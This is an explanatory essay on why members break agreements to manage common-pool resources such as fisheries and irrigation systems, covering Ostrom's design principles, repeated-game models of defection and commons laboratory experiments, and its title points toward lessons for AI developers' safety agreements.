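# Why members break agreements to manage a common-pool resource, and what this suggests for safety agreements among AI developers

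## What a commons agreement is and what counts as breaking it

A common-pool resource is one where it is hard to keep people out and where whatever one user takes is no longer there for the others. The usual examples are fishing grounds, forests, pastures, irrigation canals and groundwater basins. People who live off such a resource often agree to limit how much each may take. Some of these agreements have lasted for centuries, and others have collapsed because members stopped keeping them. Economists, political scientists, anthropologists and psychologists have tried to explain why members break an agreement that benefits them all, and to work out how much the profit from taking more explains.

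### The resource and the rules for using it

Fisheries resemble public goods such as weather forecasts in that it is hard to stop people who have contributed nothing from benefiting. But as the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) points out in *Governing the Commons*, one farmer's use of a forecast leaves just as much of it for everyone else. People therefore cannot use up a public good, even if they fail to pay for it, whereas a fish that one boat has caught is no longer available to the others.

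How hard it is to exclude people from a resource depends partly on technology. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) notes that before barbed wire, it was very expensive to keep other people's cattle off a range. It also depends on the stage of the harvest. Controlling who goes fishing is hard, but once fish are landed it is easy to control who gets them, so they can be sold like any other private good. That market contributes to overfishing, because the fisher keeps the full price of an extra fish but bears only a fraction of the damage to the stock.

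Private property and open access are arrangements that people make, or fail to make, about a resource. The same lake can belong to a single owner, a government or a group of villagers. It can also be open access, where no rule limits who may use it or how much they take. Older writers called both the villagers' lake and the lake without rules "common property", and this caused much of the later disagreement about commons.

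A renewable resource has a stock, such as the fish in a lake, and a flow, which is the amount people can take out. Suppose a lake can feed at most 1,000 tonnes of fish, and a stock of S tonnes grows by 0.4 × S × (1 − S/1000) tonnes a year. The stock stops growing at 1,000 tonnes because food is short, and it grows slowly when few fish are left to breed. It grows fastest at 500 tonnes, when it adds 100 tonnes a year. Ten boats can therefore take 10 tonnes each every year and leave the stock at 500 tonnes. Their combined catch of 100 tonnes is a sustained yield, a harvest that the resource can replace indefinitely.

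If all ten boats double their catch, the stock falls to 400 tonnes after one year, then to 296, 179 and 38, leaving only 53 tonnes to catch in the fifth year. If one boat doubles its catch, the stock is 490 tonnes after one year and 449 after five. The other nine crews could easily blame that decline on bad weather, but the fish still run out in the twenty-second year. Real stocks are less regular. Dietz and colleagues report that some scientists never accepted the premise that a stock's regrowth depends only on how hard people fished it the season before.

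### Why open access leads to overuse

In 1951 the economist H. Scott Gordon surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island in Canada and found that landings had not risen for years, although the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024, *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*). *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) sets out his explanation. Newcomers decide whether to join by comparing the cost of fishing with the average catch per boat. But boats already there would have caught much of what a newcomer takes, so the total catch rises by less than the newcomer's share. Boats keep arriving until the average catch only just covers the cost. By then the fishery has lost its rent, the surplus of revenue over cost that it could have yielded.

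Gordon put this into a few equations. With E for fishing effort, L for the catch, P for the fish population and constants a, b and c, P = a − bL and L = cEP, while fishing costs q per unit of effort. Together these give L = acE/(1 + bcE). Under open access, effort grows until L/E = q. A sole owner would stop earlier, when one more unit of effort adds only q to the total catch. Let k = ac/q, which is the catch from the first unit of effort in an unfished sea divided by the cost of that effort. Effort under open access is then 1 + √k times what a sole owner would use. For k = 4, open access means three times the effort for only 50% more fish, and nobody makes a profit.

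*The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), by the ecologist Garrett Hardin, is more famous and reaches a similar conclusion. Hardin credited an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd and, as Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) remark, did not mention Gordon. He describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal receives all the proceeds of its sale, a gain of nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the harm from the overgrazing it causes, so he bears only a fraction of −1. His gain exceeds his loss, so he adds the animal, then another, and every other herdsman reasons the same way.

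The lake gives the same result. A boat that takes 10 extra tonnes gains 10. To bring the stock back to 500 the next year, the ten boats must together give up about 10 tonnes, or one tonne each, so the boat that took extra is still nine tonnes ahead. If all ten boats take 10 extra tonnes, the stock will still be four tonnes short of 500 even if they catch nothing the next year.

Hardin saw two ways out: private ownership, or what he called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

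### Commons that have rules

Gordon's fishermen and Hardin's herdsmen have no agreement to break, a point critics stressed. In 1975 Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop argued that economists had mistaken common property for unrestricted access, when it had been a working institution since before recorded economic history. Ostrom then assembled long-lived cases from Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines in which a closed group of users had made their own rules and enforced them with little outside help. Thirty years after his essay, Hardin conceded in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (1998) that his most serious mistake had been to leave out the word "unmanaged".

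Faysse (2005), in *Coping with the Tragedy of the Commons*, reads Hardin's original essay as denying that users could design and apply rules at all. That seems slightly unfair, since Hardin recommended mutually agreed coercion, though his examples (taxes, parking fines, laws against bank robbery) are all the work of governments. Faysse also points out that a group may know exactly who belongs to it and still fail to control what its members take, which weighs against an overly optimistic reading of Ostrom. Ostrom agrees that limiting who can use a resource is not enough, since a limited number of users can still destroy it.

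An agreement therefore has to settle at least four things: who may use the resource, how much each user may take or must contribute, who monitors compliance, and how breaches are punished. The *zanjeras*, irrigation associations in Ilocos Norte in the Philippines, are an example. Where tenants founded a zanjera to win land, each founder received one share. A share carries a vote and the right to farm a proportionate piece of the land, and its holder owes labour and building materials in return. Every farmer has a plot near the head of the canal and another near the tail, so when water runs short the group can leave the bottom section dry and everyone bears some of the loss. Nine zanjeras jointly maintain a dam that the river destroys at least once a year. They divide the rebuilding into sections, one for each work team, and each team can see the others' progress. Members who stay away pay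 a fine. By-laws usually allow an association to suspend or expel members and confiscate their land.

In 1980 the average working member of these nine associations owed about 39 days of labour and missed a little over two. Five of the associations collected every fine, and one had serious trouble collecting. Some of the absences will have been due to illness rather than shirking, but an agreement can clearly survive a low but steady rate of breaches.

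From such cases Ostrom drew eight design principles, features that she thought helped to explain why the institutions lasted. In plain words:

1. Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may take from it.
2. The rules on taking suit local conditions and match what users must put in as labour, materials or money.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. The people who check on the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to them.
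5. Sanctions are graduated: they depend on how serious the breach was and on its circumstances, and users or their own officials impose them.
6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. Governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, small groups run their own affairs inside larger groups, in several layers.

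Ostrom called the list speculative and did not claim that every item was necessary; other researchers have since tested it on many more commons.

### Defection and what resembles it

Ostrom observes that agreeing to a rule in advance is easy and that the real accomplishment is following it when temptation is strong. Temptation, in the narrow sense, is what a member gains in the short run by breaking the rule while the others keep it. In the lake example, it is the extra 10 tonnes. A member defects by knowingly breaking a rule of the agreement, either for private gain or in response to others' breaches. Each part of this definition is needed because a shrinking stock does not show who shrank it or why.

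Sometimes a resource is depleted by outsiders who are not party to the agreement. Ostrom contrasts village fishers with the crews of large trawlers, who may fish anywhere along a coast and move on when the fish are gone. If trawlers empty a bay where every villager has kept to the limit, the agreement has failed to keep outsiders out, but no member has defected, so harsher penalties for villagers would not help.

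A member may also leave the agreement. Someone who gives notice under its terms and then fishes without limit can harm the stock as much as a cheat, but the remaining members know about it and can respond by cutting their own catch, bargaining, or ending the agreement. A secret breach takes those choices away from them. A member who announces an exit that the terms do not allow, and goes on fishing, is still in breach, though openly.

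Renegotiation can be harder to recognise, because the act may look exactly like cheating. In very dry spells, the downstream zanjeras send work groups upstream at night to block the channels and close their neighbours' outlets. Doing this without permission would be stealing water, but the downstream groups give notice and the upstream groups agree, so they are applying a rule for scarcity.

Honest mistakes may be the most common source of false alarms. A fisher may misjudge the weight of a catch, or think a limit covers one species when the other fishers meant it to cover all of them. Dietz and colleagues list a shared understanding of the rules among the conditions needed for them to work. But other fishers can't tell a mistake from cheating just by watching, and a cheat will usually claim to have made a mistake. This may be one reason the first sanctions in Ostrom's cases were surprisingly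 low. A small fine does little injustice to someone who miscounted, and a cheat who is fined still learns that somebody is watching.

### Two hard cases

A fisher who exceeds a quota because the family would otherwise go hungry has defected, since the breach is knowing and food for one's family is a private gain. Many people would hesitate to call this defection, but the term does not settle whether the fisher deserves blame. A definition that left out such cases would exclude one of the most likely causes of defection. Ostrom notes that people who are unsure of having enough food to survive the year will give little weight to later harvests. The remedy for hunger also differs from the remedy for greed. A quota too low for a family to live on fits local conditions badly, and an agreement could include a hardship clause that a fisher could openly use without being in breach.

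A member may keep the limit for years and give up only after coming to believe that others are exceeding it. Ostrom borrows an account of this behaviour from Margaret Levi, a political scientist who studied taxpayers. In her account, most people pay willingly as long as they believe that others are paying too, because nobody wants to be the "sucker", and enforcement serves partly to reassure them. Such people are conditional cooperators, who keep a rule as long as they believe that enough others keep it. If the agreement says that the limits lapse once total catches pass some figure, a member who then fishes freely is within the rules. Without such a clause, the member has defected, but in response to what others did or appeared to do. The member may have seen an outsider's boat, or a neighbour's honest mistake, and wrongly taken it for a breach.

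### What might make a member defect

Most obviously, members may break an agreement because they are more tempted to. Ostrom gives considerable weight to norms but grants that some gains are large enough for even strongly committed people to break them. Detection may also be weak; some rules fail because no one can check whether people follow them. Or members may notice a breach and impose a sanction too small to matter, or none. Breaches by others can themselves lead a member to break the agreement, as with Levi's taxpayers.

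Impatience is another reason members break agreements. Economists express it through the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a person gives to a gain one period later compared with the same gain now. Hunger lowers the discount factor. Insecure tenure does too, because people have little reason to save a resource they expect others to destroy anyway.

Finally, members may break rules they think are unfair, though they don't necessarily think a rule is unfair because its results are unequal. In a survey of the nine zanjeras, members of the downstream associations reported water shortages more often than those upstream. Yet when asked about their main irrigation problems, none complained about how the associations shared the water. They had devised the sharing formulas themselves, and each association received water roughly in proportion to the labour and materials it supplied.

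These causes are hard to separate in a fishery. A sharp rise in the price of fish increases the temptation for every member, but it may also attract trawlers from elsewhere and persuade members that the stock will not last. The first few breaches then give conditional cooperators a reason to follow. Someone who only counted breaches before and after the price rise would probably attribute them all to temptation.

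## Theory: when breaking the agreement pays

In Hardin's account, the herdsmen never respond to what their neighbours did last year. In a real pasture or fishery, the same people meet season after season, and if one crew breaks the limit this year, the others may break it next year. Game theorists call this a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can respond to what the others did before.

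### The basic condition

Suppose a crew earns c in a season when everyone keeps the limit, and d if it alone breaks the limit. The others notice after one season and give up on the agreement for good, and from then on everyone earns p a season. With a discount factor of δ, a crew that always keeps the limit can expect c + δc + δ²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). A crew that breaks it gets d now and p in every later season, or d + δp/(1 − δ) in all. Keeping the limit is at least as good when

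δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

If c = 10, d = 16 and p = 4, the threshold is 6/12, or 0.5. A crew that breaks the limit gains 6 this season and loses 6 in every later season. With a discount factor of 0.5, the crew values those losses at 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, which adds up to 6, the same as the gain. A less patient crew would break the limit and a more patient one would keep it.

The other crews' threat to give up on the agreement is believable, even though carrying it out may seem to hurt them. Once each crew expects everyone else to fish freely, it does best to fish freely too. The threat is weaker if the crews can meet afterwards and agree to start again, as people who depend on the same lake probably would.

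As Faysse explains, the reasoning also fails if everyone knows which season will be the last. Nobody has a reason to hold back in that season, so nobody has anything to protect in the season before it, and so on back to the first season. A risk that the fishery will close has a milder effect. A crew with a discount factor of 0.6 that sees a 20% chance of closure every year will act as if its discount factor were 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which is below the threshold.

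Even very patient crews may not cooperate. If they all fish freely every season, no crew gains by being the only one to hold back, so that outcome is stable as well. A general result in game theory, the folk theorem, is that almost any pattern of behaviour can be stable among patient players if it gives each of them at least what they would get when everybody defects. Meeting the threshold therefore makes a lasting agreement possible but does not guarantee it.

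### When prices rise

If the price of fish doubles for one season, and profits double with it, a crew earns 20 by keeping the limit and 32 by breaking it, so the temptation to break it rises from 6 to 12. The later losses are still 6 a season, because the price will be back to normal by then. The threshold therefore rises to 2/3, and a tripled price would raise it to 3/4.

Cartels have the same problem, because each firm can profit by undercutting the high price they have all agreed to keep. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) models a cartel in which demand rises and falls. The reward for undercutting depends on demand today, but the punishment depends on the future profits the firm would lose, and future demand will on average be lower than in a boom. In a cartel of N firms, one that slightly undercuts the rest takes the whole market and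 gains N − 1 times its agreed profit. When demand is high enough, this gain outweighs the punishment.

The firms in the model foresee this, however, and prevent cheating by setting a lower price during a boom, which leaves less to gain from undercutting. Fishers could similarly loosen the limit. A crew with a discount factor of 0.6 values the later losses in the example at 9, so it would break the limit to gain 12. If a looser limit let each crew earn 23 instead of 20 that season, the gain from breaking it would be at most 9 and the agreement would survive, though fewer fish would be left.

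The 1984 working paper *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* also considers firms that can choose only between the full cartel price and open competition. In that case, a strong boom ends cooperation until the boom is over. A fishery that can't adjust its limit in mid-season is closer to this case. The paper cites price wars among railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s, when demand was high. Cement prices also tended to be lower in booms. The traditional view was that price wars happen in recessions, and Rotemberg and Saloner concede that one could build a model in which they do.

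A boat can't fully exploit a boom if its hold is already full. Knittel and Lepore (2006), in *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels*, modeled firms that choose their capacity before competing on price, and still found that cartel prices could be lower in booms.

By contrast, if all three payoffs double permanently, the threshold is (32 − 20)/(32 − 8), which is still 0.5. The gain from breaking the agreement doubles, but so does the loss from a collapse. This assumes that c, d and p all rise in the same proportion, which may not be true if fuel and wages stay the same.

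Many agreements fine a member for a breach and then carry on. Suppose a breach has a 0.5 chance of detection and the fine is 12. The expected fine is 6, just enough to offset a temptation of 6, so it deters even a crew that cares nothing about next season. If payoffs double permanently, the temptation rises to 12 but the expected fine stays at 6. The group would then have to double the fine or catch every offender. It could avoid this problem by setting the fine at twice the illegal profit, so that the fine rises with the price of fish.

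By this calculation, the small first fines that Ostrom found in long-lived commons should deter almost nobody. Either something else was holding people back, or the fines served mainly as a warning of harsher penalties to come.

### Delay, noise and excuses

If a breach goes unnoticed for k seasons, the crew earns d in each of them before the agreement collapses. The condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

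With k = 3 and the original payoffs, the discount factor must be at least 0.79, since 0.79 cubed is about 0.5. With k = 10, it must be at least 0.93. Quick detection helps in the same way. A crew with a discount factor of only 0.5 per year has a factor of about 0.94 per month, so even this impatient crew would keep the limit if the others would notice an oversized catch within a month.

Often the crews see only the state of the stock, which also depends on the weather. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel with a similar difficulty. Its members see the market price but not one another's sales, so when the price falls, they can't tell whether somebody cheated or demand was weak. If they ignored low prices, cheating would be safe. So whenever the price falls below a certain level, they compete freely for a while and then return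 to the agreement.

Suppose that on the lake, one year in ten is poor when every crew keeps the limit, and one year in two is poor when a single crew breaks it. After a poor year, everyone fishes freely for a fixed number of seasons. If the crews have a discount factor of 0.9, four seasons of free fishing are too few to deter a breach, but five are enough. With five, no crew gains by cheating, so none does, but bad weather still triggers the punishment. On average the crews spend ten seasons under the limit and then five fishing freely, and their average earnings fall from 10 to 8. They could work out that the last poor year was bad luck, but if they excused it, nothing would deter cheating. If one year in five were poor even when every crew kept the limit, no period of free fishing would be long enough to deter a breach.

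Allowing excuses causes a similar problem. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* models a group in which contributing to a common good would harm people in hardship more than it would help the group. It would be best to excuse them, but only they know how much contributing would harm them, and opportunists can plead hardship too. Rigid rules are harder for opportunists to exploit, although they sometimes require a contribution that does more harm than good. Opportunists could exploit a hardship clause in a fishery agreement in the same way unless neighbours could check who was really in need.

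### When even a sole owner would overfish

So far we have assumed that each season is like the last. In a fishery, though, the fish that crews leave in the water breed, so leaving them is an investment in future catches. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that this investment may not pay even for a sole owner, who has no agreement to break.

In the lake from the first section, a very small stock grows by almost 40% a year. If fishing costs nothing, an owner who spares one of the last tonnes will have about 1.4 tonnes a year later. Waiting is worthwhile only if the owner's discount factor is above 1/1.4, or about 0.71. A less patient owner would sell every fish as soon as possible. Even an owner with a discount factor of 0.95 would keep the stock at about 434 tonnes instead of the 500 that give the largest sustained yield. For a whale population that grew by at most 5% a year, it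 would be worth sparing any whales only if the owner's discount factor were above 0.95.

Fishing costs give the stock some protection, because the last few fish are expensive to find, but a higher price for fish can make them worth looking for. Ten crews with a discount factor of 0.6 would be patient enough to keep the agreement in the earlier example, where the payoffs never change. On this lake, if fishing cost nothing, the same crews would have no common interest in a sustained yield, and they might all agree to empty the lake without anyone defecting.

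### Fairness and disapproval

These crews care only about their own earnings. In *Appropriating the Commons*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2002) used a model in which some people also dislike inequality. Such a person's satisfaction is their own earnings, minus α times the average amount by which others are ahead of them, minus β times the average amount by which others are behind. Both averages include everyone else in the group, with a zero in the first for anyone who is not ahead and a zero in the second for anyone who is not behind. The model assumes that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead (α ≥ β) and that β is less than 1.

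A crew with β = 0.6 that breaks the limit alone earns 16 while the others earn about 10. To this crew the breach is worth only 16 − 0.6 × 6 = 12.4. Its temptation falls from 6 to 2.4, and the threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.29. Permanently doubling all payoffs doesn't change the threshold, because the crew's discomfort grows in proportion to the gap in earnings. If conscience instead subtracted a fixed amount from the value of a breach, say 8, it would outweigh a temptation of 6 but not one of 12. Ostrom's remark that some gains are too large for even committed people to resist fits a fixed deduction better.

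Fair-minded users also abandon restraint when someone else takes more. Falk and colleagues analysed a single round of a harvesting game from other researchers' experiments. They found that one purely selfish user rules out any outcome in which everyone takes the same restrained amount, because that user takes more and the fair-minded users then take more to catch up. If a quarter of people are selfish, which Falk and colleagues think is optimistic, only about one in ten groups of eight will have no selfish member. Some users can still show restraint while others don't, but more than half the group would have to be fair-minded, and their dislike of being ahead would have to be fairly strong relative to their dislike of being behind. Falk and colleagues doubt that such people are common.

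The agreement is much more likely to hold if users can pay to reduce the earnings of someone who has taken too much. A selfish person would never pay for this in the last round. But in a group of two, a person with α = 4 who has fallen behind will give up $1 if it costs the other person at least $1.25. People who dislike being ahead have a further reason to punish, since otherwise they would end up better off than those who paid to do it. So the more people are willing to punish, the more each is willing to pay. If punishment is cheap enough, the selfish users keep to the limit and nobody has to punish them.

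In 1996, the economists Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan studied whether people who punish violators would last if everyone copied whoever was doing best. In their model, some users break the rule, some keep it, and some keep it and also punish violators at a loss to themselves. The model has two stable outcomes. Either everybody breaks the rule, or nobody does and enough punishers remain to keep violators out. When there is nobody to punish, punishers do as well as everyone else but no better, so nothing keeps their numbers up. A village could lose most of its punishers during years without violations and find out only when someone broke the rule.

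### Abundance and scarcity

Tavoni, Schlüter and Levin (2012) modelled users who face social disapproval if they take too much, in *The survival of the conformist*. *Robustness of norm-driven cooperation in the commons to environmental variability* (Schlüter, Tavoni and Levin, 2014) turned this model into a simulation of individual users who share a resource such as an underground water supply. Rule-keepers might refuse to lend machinery to a farmer who pumps too much. They treat the worst offenders most harshly, but their disapproval works only if enough users keep the rules. Users meet in pairs, and the one who is doing worse may copy the other.

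With an average inflow of 50 units, rule-keepers could coexist with a few violators. Above 50, cooperation collapsed, and at 20 or below, about 60% of users ended up keeping the rule. In both cases, the number of users who kept the rule at the start made no difference to the outcome. Much as with the fixed fine, more water makes overuse more profitable, but disapproval hurts a violator no more than before.

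Variation in the inflow also affected cooperation. Small fluctuations could destroy it, because violators did especially well in wet years and others copied them. Large fluctuations made it more stable, because they lowered average returns and hurt violators most. Real users may react differently to uncertainty. Schlüter and colleagues had seen irrigators in Uzbekistan take as much water as they could in case of a shortage later.

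In *Managing ecological thresholds of a risky commons*, users also show less restraint when the resource is abundant, but only temporarily. If inspection is weak, punishment is light and the resource regrows at a moderate rate, users cooperate when the resource is nearly gone and defect once it has recovered, and this cycle repeats indefinitely.

Richter, van Soest and Grasman, in *Contagious cooperation, temptation, and ecosystem collapse*, came to the opposite conclusion about scarcity. Cooperators in their model take a fair share of what would be best for the group, so they fish less as the stock shrinks. Violators don't cut back in the same way, and the cooperators' income falls further and further behind theirs. If C of the N users cooperate, and cooperators earn y₁ while violators earn y₂, the number of cooperators changes at the rate

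aC(N − C)/N − bC(1 − y₁/y₂),

where a and b are constants. The part before the minus sign is persuasion: cooperators meet violators and win some of them over. The part after it is temptation, which grows as y₁ falls relative to y₂.

Scarcity thus leads users to defect, which makes fish scarcer still. At first, population growth or better fishing gear reduces cooperation only slightly. Past a certain point, one more small improvement in the gear makes cooperation collapse, and undoing that improvement isn't enough to restore it. In the simplest version of the model, ten users who all fish selfishly earn about a third of what they could earn together from the same stock, and a hundred users earn about 4%.

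Much of the disagreement between Schlüter's and Richter's models comes from what the limit requires people to do. Schlüter's rule-keepers always make the same effort, so scarcity mainly makes overuse less rewarding, while Richter's cooperators have to give up more as the stock falls. A limit usually has to tighten to protect a shrinking stock, which is a reason to prefer Richter's result as a guide to a fishery in decline. But people may also respond to the absolute gain from overfishing, which shrinks with the stock, so I can't conclude that his result is the better guide. Richter's model keeps the price of fish constant, but a price rise could still start the same spiral if it led a few crews to overfish and the stock fell.

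### How one breach spreads

Conditional cooperators differ in how much cheating they will tolerate before they cheat too. Suppose one of ten crews breaks the limit for reasons of its own. Another will break it after seeing one breach, another after seeing two, and so on up to nine. All ten crews end up breaking it. Now suppose the most easily provoked crew needs to see two breaches instead of one. Then nobody follows the first crew, and the other nine keep the limit. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example about riots. The two groups are almost identical, so a collapse doesn't prove that most members were eager to cheat.

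*Cascading Defections from Cooperation Triggered by Present-Biased Behaviors in the Commons* (Persichina, 2016) starts from the fact that many people are present-biased, meaning that they discount a delay that starts now more heavily than an equal delay later on. A crew may sincerely plan in winter to catch 10 tonnes, then decide in summer that 12 is reasonable. In the model, such people don't realise they are biased.

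Three crews that all mean to cooperate might catch 10, 11 and 12 tonnes. They see one another's catches but not the reasons for them. The crew with 10 tonnes sees that both others caught more, concludes that at least one of them is cheating, and from then on catches as much as it can. The crew with 11 tonnes now has the smallest catch, and a season later it draws the same conclusion. Soon all three are catching as much as they can. The most restrained crew was the first to defect, and the crew with 12 tonnes, which had made something like an honest mistake, thinks the others turned on it for no reason.

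In Persichina's account, resource users already suspect that some of them are cheating, and they cannot explain their actions to one another. Users who defect do not return to cooperating. Talking to one another, at the harbour for example, might be enough to stop one defection from leading to others.

### Why higher prices can strengthen an agreement

Monitoring costs money, and it is more likely to be worth paying for when the resource is more valuable. In the original example, the agreement is worth 6 a season to each crew, the difference between 10 and 4. If a warden would cost each crew 8 a season, the crews are better off without one, even if the agreement then fails. If payoffs permanently double, the agreement is worth 12 and the warden is worth hiring. Faysse describes a model by McCarthy and colleagues (2001) in which a community chooses how much to spend on monitoring. The community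 spends more when its members have more to gain from overuse, and the result falls between the best outcome and that of unrestrained harvesting.

A higher price can also increase what members lose in a collapse. In Gordon's account, newcomers keep arriving until the surplus is gone, so income after a collapse may stay at 4 whatever the price of fish. If c and d double permanently while p stays at 4, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 12/28, or about 0.43.

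In 2009 the economists Brian Copeland and Scott Taylor built a fuller theory along these lines. In their model, a higher price can move a resource from open access to effective limits, because users have more to lose if they are caught and shut out. But where the authorities are weak, there are many boats or the resource grows slowly, it may remain open access at any price.

The effect of a price rise therefore depends on how long it lasts. A one-season boom gives every crew a reason to cheat and may end before anyone can hire a warden. If the rise lasts, the group has time to respond, although the stock may collapse first.

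### What the models leave open

Applying this theory to a real fishery requires numbers that are hard to get. Nobody can observe a crew's discount factor directly, and while the agreement holds, crews can only guess what they would earn after a collapse. Small errors can matter. In one set of Schlüter's simulations, lowering the maximum strength of disapproval from 0.34 to 0.33 wiped out cooperation at some high levels of overuse.

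Researchers can't tell from catches which model is right, because temptation and mistrust of the neighbours can lead to the same breaches. To tell the two apart, they would have to control what people can earn and see, or at least ask them what they thought the others were doing.

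## Laboratory experiments: temptation, promises and punishment

In a laboratory, an experimenter decides what people can earn, what they can see of one another's choices, and whether they can talk or punish. Kopelman, Weber and Messick (2002) explain in *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas* that when people are randomly assigned to conditions that differ in only one respect, that difference probably caused any change in their behaviour. Researchers cannot randomly assign fishing villages to high or low fish prices.

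The best-known experiments on commons agreements are those of Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner at Indiana University. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), they asked whether people would keep an agreement that no outside authority enforced. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes, who thought that covenants without the sword were only words. They tested agreements alone, punishment alone, and the two together.

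### The token game

In each round, eight players each receive 10 tokens in one version of the game and 25 in another. Each player chooses how many to put into a safe option, which earns 5 points per token, and how many to put into a shared resource. If the group puts X tokens into the resource, it returns 23X − 0.25X² points in total, and each player gets a share in proportion to the tokens they put in. The tokens are like working hours that a fisher can spend on the lake or in a factory at a fixed wage.

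Since every token could have earned 5 points elsewhere, the surplus from the resource is 18X − 0.25X². It peaks at 324 points when X = 36, an average of 4.5 tokens and 40.5 points per player. At 72 tokens the surplus is zero, as in Gordon's open-access fishery.

A selfish player considers only their own part of the surplus. With x tokens in the resource, a player earns x(18 − 0.25X) more than the safe option would have paid. One more token adds 18 − 0.25X − 0.25x, because it also lowers the return on the tokens the player has already put in. The player keeps adding tokens until this figure reaches zero. If all eight do the same, X = 8x and 18 − 2.25x = 0, so each puts in 8 tokens. The total is 64 tokens and the surplus is 128 points, about 40% of the maximum. No player can gain by changing only their own choice, so this is the game's self-interested equilibrium.

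Groups that could not talk ended up close to the total predicted for self-interested players, which was 64 tokens, or 8 each. Falk and colleagues list last-round totals of 60, 63 and 70 for three groups whose players had 10 tokens each, and of 63, 64 and 78 for three groups whose players had 25. But few individuals put in exactly 8. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) describes a pulsing pattern in which players put in more tokens while the resource paid better than the safe option, cut back when the return collapsed, and started again when it recovered. Some players said afterwards that they had followed a similar rule of thumb. In a 2006 experiment by Jose Apesteguia, it made little difference whether players knew the formula for their earnings.

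People can therefore overuse a resource without calculating how to profit at the others' expense. These players had no agreement to break, so they were not defecting either.

### A larger temptation

Giving each player 25 tokens instead of 10 raises the temptation to break an agreement, even though the selfish theory predicts an equilibrium of 8 tokens per player either way. If the group has agreed on an average of 4.5 tokens, a player who complies earns 40.5 points of surplus. A player with 10 tokens who breaks the agreement does best to put in all of them and earns about 76 points, so the temptation is about 36. A player with 25 does best to put in 20 and earns about 102, so the temptation is about 62. By the formula in the previous section, the discount factor needed to sustain the agreement rises from 0.59 to 0.72. The breach also does more harm, leaving each of the other seven players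 with 23 points instead of 34.

Without communication, groups with 10 tokens per player earned 37% of the possible surplus. Groups with 25 tokens per player earned −3%, so they would have done slightly better to leave the resource alone. They did worst in the early rounds. Eight players with 25 tokens each can put up to 200 into the resource, compared with 80 when they have 10 each, so their early mistakes can reduce their earnings far more.

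When players could talk before every round, groups with 10 tokens per player earned nearly 100% of the possible surplus. Players put in more than they had agreed on 19 of 368 occasions, a defection rate of 5%. With 25 tokens per player, groups earned 62% of the possible surplus and the defection rate was 13%. In a group of eight, that is about one breach per round, compared with two in every five rounds with 10 tokens. The temptation to defect had risen by roughly 70% and the defection rate had more than doubled, though 87% of choices still kept to the agreement.

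Defection may not account for all of the missing surplus. If one player in every round committed the most profitable breach and the other seven stuck to the optimum, the group would still earn 81% of the possible surplus. The groups averaged only 62%, so either the breaches came in clusters or some groups had agreed to put in the wrong number of tokens. Results differed considerably between groups.

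Giving players more tokens is also more like giving fishers bigger boats than like raising the price of fish. Ostrom and her colleagues changed the number of tokens but not the price. If the resource had paid twice as much per round and the safe option still paid 5, the temptation in the 10-token game would have risen from 36 to about 76 points, though players could have put in no more tokens than before. The result supports the idea that people break agreements more often when doing so is more profitable, but the players with 25 tokens also faced a harder problem and could do more damage by accident.

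Mestelman (2014) notes in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* that most extensions of these experiments have used the smaller endowment. Much of the later laboratory evidence on commons agreements therefore comes from the version in which people were least tempted to break them.

### Talking and promising

Selfish players should ignore a promise that nobody enforces, which economists call "cheap talk". In the Indiana experiments, players first completed ten rounds in silence. Before each later round, they left their terminals, discussed what to do face to face, and returned to make their choices in private. After each round they learned the group's total but not how much each player had put in, so they could only scold an unidentified defector. One player complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon". In many cases, defectors then returned to the agreed number.

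The basic model in the previous section assumes that members respond to a breach by giving up on the agreement for good. Ostrom reports that players instead got angry, told the culprit off and carried on with the agreement. This makes the small first fines in long-lived commons easier to understand, since a scolding often worked even though it cost the culprit no money. Perhaps defectors felt ashamed, or realised that the others had noticed and that the agreement might not survive many more breaches. This supports graduated sanctions only indirectly, because nobody in these discussions imposed a heavier penalty for a second offence.

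Falk and colleagues use the fairness model from the previous section to explain why talking helps. If enough players dislike inequality, the game has good and bad stable outcomes, and discussion helps the group settle on a good one. Citing the Indiana group's 1994 book, they give yields of 21% without communication, 55% with one discussion and 73% with repeated discussions. The first and last figures differ from the −3% and 62% that Ostrom reports, presumably because the two sets average over different sessions or rounds, but talking makes a large difference in both.

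Talking also increases cooperation in public goods games, where players contribute to a common fund instead of taking from a common resource. In 1995 David Sally combined the results of more than 100 such experiments and found that communication raised cooperation by about 45% in games with one round and 40% in repeated games. Communication has helped in all of the roughly two dozen laboratory experiments that tested it with common-pool resources up to 2021.

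Kopelman and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in which e-mail promoted cooperation as well as face-to-face conversation did when the task was simple. When the task was complex, people cooperated more after talking face to face.

### Fines with and without an agreement

The Indiana group tested fines in the 25-token game, where defection was more common. Players could now see what each of the others had put in, and after ten rounds they could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. Many did, and they fined more often when the fee was low and when the fine was large relative to the fee.

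Fines alone raised the yield to 39%, but the fees and fines cancelled out the gain. When players had one discussion before the fines began, the yield was 85%, or 69% after subtracting fees and fines.

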